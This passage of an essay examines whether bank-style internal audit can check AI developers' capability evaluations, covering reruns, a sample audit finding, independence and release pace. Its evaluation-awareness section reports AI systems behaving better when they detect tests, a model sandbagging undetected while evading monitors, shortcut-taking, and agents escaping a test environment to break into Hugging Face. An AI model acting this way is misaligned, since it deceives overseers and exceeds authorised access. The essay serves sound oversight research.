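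The auditor needs permission to see these records, which may contain working attack code. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors examine such material in a "clean room", a secure environment from which they cannot copy anything. If the company refuses access, she can still check policies and minutes, but Gomez and colleagues say she should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects her conclusions.

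An auditor would learn less from rerunning an AI system's tasks than from rerunning most bank models. The loan-loss formula gives the same answer every time, but an AI system may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. If the system has a 5 percent chance of solving each task, a rerun of three tasks will produce at least one success about 14 percent of the time, even when the original record was accurate. A success would not prove that the team had misreported anything, and three more failures would add little. Reruns are more useful for checking the set-up. For example, the auditor could check whether the simulated network still crashes, or whether the settings in the log produce the kind of run that the team described.

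An auditor is still auditing as long as she keeps the evaluation team's method and checks whether they applied and reported it correctly. If she makes ten attempts at each task, writes new tasks or chooses her own pass mark, she is evaluating the system, because she is producing a better estimate of its ability. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this freedom, because an auditor who must accept the company's metrics may miss problems the company would prefer she didn't find. That is a good argument for outside assessors, but on the bank pattern an assessor with this freedom is a validator, and someone else would have to audit her work.

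Auditing and evaluation can look alike, since both may involve a specialist running the same software. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what the company does with the result. If executives use it to decide whether the system is below the threshold, the auditor is acting as an evaluator, even if she ran only a few tasks.

### A sample finding

Auditors often write up a problem in five parts. The finding on elicitation might read as follows.

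| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The evaluation standard requires ten attempts at each task unless the head of safety approves an exception in writing before the test. |
| Condition | The evaluation team made one attempt at each of the 20 tasks. The head of safety had approved no exception. |
| Cause | The testing software makes one attempt unless someone changes the setting, and nobody is responsible for checking the settings against the standard. |
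| Consequence | The company released the system on evidence that could not support its conclusion. A system that would solve 26 percent of the tasks in ten attempts could still have scored zero in this test more than half the time. |
| Action | The head of evaluations should repeat the test to the standard within 30 days and make someone responsible for checking the settings. Meanwhile, the chief executive should decide in writing whether to apply the stronger safeguards. Internal audit will check the settings of the next five evaluations before it closes the finding. |

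If the finding had not stated the cause, managers might have sent staff a reminder and left the software unchanged. Gomez and colleagues' sample finding, about incident logs, has entries for the risk rating, management's response and the person responsible, which would all be useful here. It has no separate entries for the criterion or the cause.

The auditor does not claim that the system is above the threshold, because she doesn't know whether it is. She leaves the choice of safeguards to the chief executive. But the system is already in use and her final report may be weeks away, so she would tell the board immediately that the question is open.

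### When nobody has validated the evaluation

Now suppose the developer has no independent reviewers, so the file contains no review memo. The auditor can still check the inventory, the tested version, the attempts, the failed runs and the summary for the chief executive, but she has no independent review to assess.

The chief executive may well ask the auditor to do the missing review herself. She has read the transcripts and knows the evaluation better than anyone outside the team, so it would be convenient if she confirmed that the system was below the threshold. She should decline and report to the board that no independent person has checked the evaluation, which decisions depend on it, and who should arrange a review. If she approved the result, her next audit of the evaluation process would include her own approval. The directors would also think they had both a review and an audit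 when they had only one person's opinion, and managers would have less reason to hire reviewers.

She can decline and still report that 20 tasks were too few to support the company's conclusion, because this helps the board understand why the missing review matters. Management still makes the decision if she points out a flaw, but she would become part of that decision if she certified the result.

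The case for an exception is that someone should review a dangerous system now, even if doing so makes that person less independent later. A small start-up might fairly claim the exception that the IIA makes for banks without separate validators. A company that can afford to train one of the most capable AI systems can also pay reviewers, although it may have trouble finding qualified ones quickly.

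In an emergency, the company could borrow a specialist from internal audit to review the evaluation, if she takes no part in any later audit of it and the board knows about the arrangement. The 2011 bank guidance allowed auditors to help with validation on similar terms. The finding that the company lacks independent reviewers should stay open until management appoints some, because the next system's evaluation will also need an independent review.

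## Where does the comparison with banks fail?

The fictional auditor found serious faults in the hacking test using only the company's own records. Besides records, a bank's auditor usually has past outcomes to compare with forecasts, models that can't detect when they are being tested, and a regulator who may follow up. An AI company's auditor may have none of these. She also has to keep up with much faster releases and report to directors whose company may not bear most of the harm if an evaluation is wrong.

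### Severe harms are too rare to check forecasts against

A bank with 10,000 personal loans learns within a year whether it expected too few defaults. An AI developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 per year learns almost nothing from a year without one. If the true chance were one in 100, ten years without a catastrophe would still be 90 percent likely, compared with 99 percent if the developer was right. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence would take 299 years without a catastrophe, and developers will have replaced their systems many times by then. An auditor could therefore confirm that staff followed a procedure for estimating risk, but nobody would know whether the procedure works.

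Banks have a milder version of this problem with stress-test models, which they can check against few actual outcomes. In 2013, the Federal Reserve recommended sensitivity analysis or rival models for such cases. It also praised banks that were open about which models had not been validated and that restricted the use of those models. Supervisors still expected both validation and audit.

Sensitivity analysis carries over well to capability tests. The fictional evaluation team could run its hacking tasks with one, three and ten attempts, with and without web search. The conclusion that the system was below the 10 percent threshold would not depend on these settings if it solved between 2 and 4 percent of the tasks every time, but would depend on them if its score ranged from 2 to 26 percent.

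The step from capability to harm is much harder to test this way. A bank forecasting losses in a deep recession at least has records from milder ones. Suppose a developer estimates that 200 groups could use its system for a serious cyberattack, that 5 percent of them would try in a given year, and that 2 percent of those attempts would succeed. That gives 0.2 successful attacks a year. If each estimate could be five times too high or too low, sensitivity analysis would show a range from 0.0016 to 25 attacks a year, but it couldn't narrow that range.

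Checking a model against a rival model has a similar limit. An outside evaluator such as METR can make a second estimate of what a system can do, and a large disagreement would be a useful warning. But two forecasts of a catastrophe may agree only because both teams started from the same guesses, and there may never be an outcome to show they were wrong.

Before release, developers estimate what a system can do and how it will behave, and users may prove them wrong within weeks. Developers can therefore back-test many of their capability estimates, though not their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

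Incidents also provide evidence. Anthropic, citing greater uncertainty, raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk from misaligned systems from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how its systems behaved in cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then drew on the incident to build a test of whether a system given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

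That is encouraging, but OpenAI knew which failure to look for, much as the bank's auditors did when they built a rival trading model after the March losses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of its safety testing, cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the system is reliable in other settings.

Because outcomes are scarce, the bank precedent supports only a narrower audit of AI evaluations. An auditor can report whether the developer varied its assumptions, compared its capability estimates with later use and revised its risk assessment after incidents, but she should tell the board that she can't confirm that an estimate of one in 1,000 is accurate. The Federal Reserve offered no evidence in 2013 that its substitutes for outcome testing catch bad stress-test models, so even in banking they are a second-best option.

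### An AI system may recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell a test from real use. A loan-loss formula gives the same answer whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI system that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, or hide an ability that would lead the developer to restrict the system.

Suppose a system recognises 80 percent of its test runs as tests and breaks the rules in 2 percent of those. It mistakes the other 20 percent for real use and breaks the rules in 20 percent of those. The test will show a rate of 5.6 percent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20), although the rate in real use is 20 percent. An auditor who reran the test would get about 5.6 percent again and might report that she had confirmed the result.

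In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that special training had reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. But the systems often reasoned about whether they were being tested, and the researchers found that believing they were being tested made them less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore not have carried over to real use.

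More recent systems are good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI systems on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each system answered up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and the transcript was scored by how many answers pointed to a test. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, the best system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the test higher about 89 percent of the time, and the weakest systems did so about 76 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Among the systems from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

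Li and colleagues did not measure whether systems detect tests without being asked or act on what they detect. Their method also needs validation, because questions that worked well for one system could understate another's ability.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a system's awareness of being tested affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company used tools that read a system's internal activity and scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a specific choice the system made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 percent and Opus 5 in 32 percent. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the system's behaviour, or in which direction.

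In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. If a developer set a limit of 10 percent, Fable 5.2 would pass only with that line in the prompt. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative.

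Cues about monitoring can also affect how AI systems answer, at least in older systems. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) reports that researchers gave ten mostly older systems everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The systems chose the option that fitted the rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers.

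Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six AI systems responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a system that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the rate substantially in the other. A developer may not know which way its results are wrong, so it can't correct them by adding a fixed safety margin.

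People also behave differently when they know what a bank is checking. A borrower might move a cousin's $5,000 into his account for the week when the lender looks at his balance. The lender can ask for a year of statements instead, and it will eventually see whether he repays. AI developers can compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI is starting to track the difference. Such comparisons work for common behaviour, but they may never capture a dangerous act that happens once in a million uses.

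Developers can also run a kind of sensitivity analysis by suppressing the internal signals associated with awareness of being tested and seeing whether behaviour changes. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.6. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model would be more open to misuse in deployment, or whether suspecting a test was part of how it recognised misuse.

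These checks may become less reliable as systems improve. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not always verbalize its awareness of being tested, so reading its reasoning would not reveal every case. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

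Evaluation awareness limits the precedent more than the shortage of outcomes does, because it undermines reperformance, one of the auditor's strongest tools. By rerunning a test of behaviour, an auditor can confirm that staff recorded the result correctly, but not that the system behaves the same way in real use. Capability tests are less affected when the system succeeds, since a system that breaks into a network without cheating has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is weaker evidence because the system may have been holding back.

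An auditor can still find missing attempts, crashed runs and unapproved exceptions, because finding them doesn't depend on the system's honesty. She can also check whether the evaluators measured the system's awareness of being tested and allowed for it in their conclusions. If they didn't, she should report that a good result on a behavioural test is unverified.

### Developers release systems faster than auditors can finish

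Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and had released Fable 5.2 by 11 November. If auditors had begun a 100-day review of the company's cyber evaluations on 9 June, following the sample plan described earlier, they would have finished on 17 September, after Fable 5.1 was released and five days before Opus 5.5 was.

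Ordinary audit schedules are slower still. Gomez and colleagues report that auditors typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years. In December 2025, they put the interval between major AI releases at about 110 days, which is longer than any of the gaps in Anthropic's list.

The evidence about a single system can also change during an audit. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and revised it on three dates that month. On 9 September it clarified how its alignment tests related to training. On 22 September it corrected results from a misconfigured health evaluation, noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and added information on two more systems. A week later it added a set of always-on agents powered by Astra to the card. An auditor who collected her evidence on 3 September would have relied on the uncorrected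 health results.

Bank auditors judge the validation process from a sample and don't review every model before the bank uses it. Auditors at an AI company would likewise only have to keep up with changes to the evaluation process, while independent reviewers would have to keep up with every release.

That process usually lasts longer than any one system. If nobody corrects it, the one-attempt setting in the fictional audit could spoil the evaluation of every system released in the next year. An auditor who finds the setting after the first release is too late for that system but can protect the next one. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about an AI system to go out of date fastest and findings about who has the authority to decide to last longest.

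For urgent problems, they suggest rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. They also recommend continuous auditing, in which software looks for problems as they arise. For example, a program could check every night whether the number of attempts in each evaluation's log matches the written standard. It would catch the one-attempt error within a day, although it could not judge whether the tasks were realistic. Gomez and colleagues warn that continuous auditing is expensive to set up and that frequent conventional audits take staff away from safety work.

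Evaluation processes can change quickly too, especially when a company grows fast or has just had an incident, so auditors would need to update their plan during the year. They should also count how often the company releases a system before the independent review is complete. The Federal Reserve's exception for urgent business needs would be easy to abuse, because a developer under competitive pressure could call every release urgent. Mistakes may also be harder to reverse. A bank can stop using a bad loan-loss model in a day, whereas a developer can't recover a system's weights once someone has stolen them.

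The bank precedent still applies despite the difference in pace, as long as auditors review the standing process and someone else independently checks each important evaluation before release.

### Developers write their own standards

An auditor needs a standard to judge the work against, but AI developers can change their own standards whenever they like. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, amended it in April and put another version into effect on 8 July. Such changes may be improvements, but the freedom to make them weakens audit. If the fictional company reduced its required number of attempts from ten to one, the auditor's finding on elicitation would disappear even though the test had not improved.

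AI evaluations still have few outside standards. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, invited comments on draft practices for automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software runs and scores. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The draft practices are voluntary and cover only automated benchmarks.

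NIST proposed statistical models for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores and applied them to 22 AI systems on three benchmarks. An auditor could use these models to check a margin of error, but not to decide whether a set of hacking tasks resembles real attacks.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments. Each organisation would adapt the method to its own goals, so an auditor would still depend on the company's choices. NIST also asked for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Banks settled the meaning of validation long ago, so their auditors can concentrate on whether the bank did it properly.

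In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that excludes how to build evaluations and how to interpret their results. It also excludes adversarial tests of safeguards and tests of AI agents, and refers readers to other guidance on agents. An auditor could use arithmetic to demonstrate the main flaw in the fictional evaluation, but could not cite this document, because the flaw was in how the results were interpreted.

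NIST has also begun testing AI systems on data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A developer can't rewrite such a test after a bad result. But the programme starts with systems that interpret images and text, so it doesn't yet give auditors a standard for dangerous capabilities.

US bank auditors now also rely mainly on their own banks' policies, which is the best reply to this objection. An auditor at an AI company can also audit changes to the standard. She can apply the version in force on the day of the test, then list any later change that would have turned a failure into a pass. For each change, she can ask who approved it and whether they already knew the result. Some findings need no technical standard, such as a finding that the chief executive's summary left out the number of attempts.

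This reply doesn't solve the problem of authority. Bank examiners can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, so a bank's directors have a reason to listen to an auditor who warns of one. In the United States, no examiner has comparable powers over AI companies to back up an auditor's warning. The European code of practice at least gives the auditor a written commitment to cite.

Because AI evaluations lack outside criteria, the bank precedent only helps auditors check whether a company followed its own standard and reported the results honestly. They can criticise a standard that is plainly too weak, but they can't settle what an adequate one would be or make the company adopt it.

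### Most of the harm may fall on outsiders

The Federal Reserve now defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples include financial losses, errors in financial reports and poor risk decisions. Most of these hurt the bank itself. If internal auditors tell a bank's directors that the loan-loss model is wrong, the directors have a financial reason to have it fixed.

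An AI company's directors may have less reason than a bank's to act on their auditor's findings. Suppose a company worth $100 billion would make a $2 billion profit by releasing a new system, but the release has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. The shareholders can't lose more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion, which is less than the profit. Outsiders bear at least $9 billion. Directors who consider only the shareholders would approve the release even if their auditor had described the risk perfectly.

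Banks can also harm outsiders, as Silicon Valley Bank's failure did. Regulators imposed capital requirements, inspected banks' models and restricted some of them, rather than leaving that problem to internal auditors. The banking precedent therefore supports using internal audit alongside outside controls.

Internal auditors who report to the board can still help protect outsiders. They can score each risk separately for possible harm to the company and to other people. A faulty hacking evaluation might score 2 out of 5 for the company and 5 for everyone else, and the auditors would give it priority because of the 5. Auditors can also check whether the company's risk assessment counts harm to people who never use its products, and whether staff promptly warn outsiders when an incident affects them.

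The auditor could report to others besides the ordinary board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. A board with a legal duty to consider the public would also have more reason to act on her report. But she can't create that duty herself, and if her reports stay confidential, the people at risk won't know what she found.

Outsiders have had some chance to influence the criteria. Civil rights and civil society groups submitted the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) to strengthen and expand NIST's proposed practices. If developers adopted criteria that such groups had helped write, internal auditors could check whether the developers met them. The groups would still depend on the developers to publish the results.

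Given this objection, internal audit modeled on the banks' cannot protect the public by itself. An auditor can make sure directors know who would be harmed by a mistake, but if the company still profits from taking the risk, only liability, regulation or some other outside pressure will stop it.
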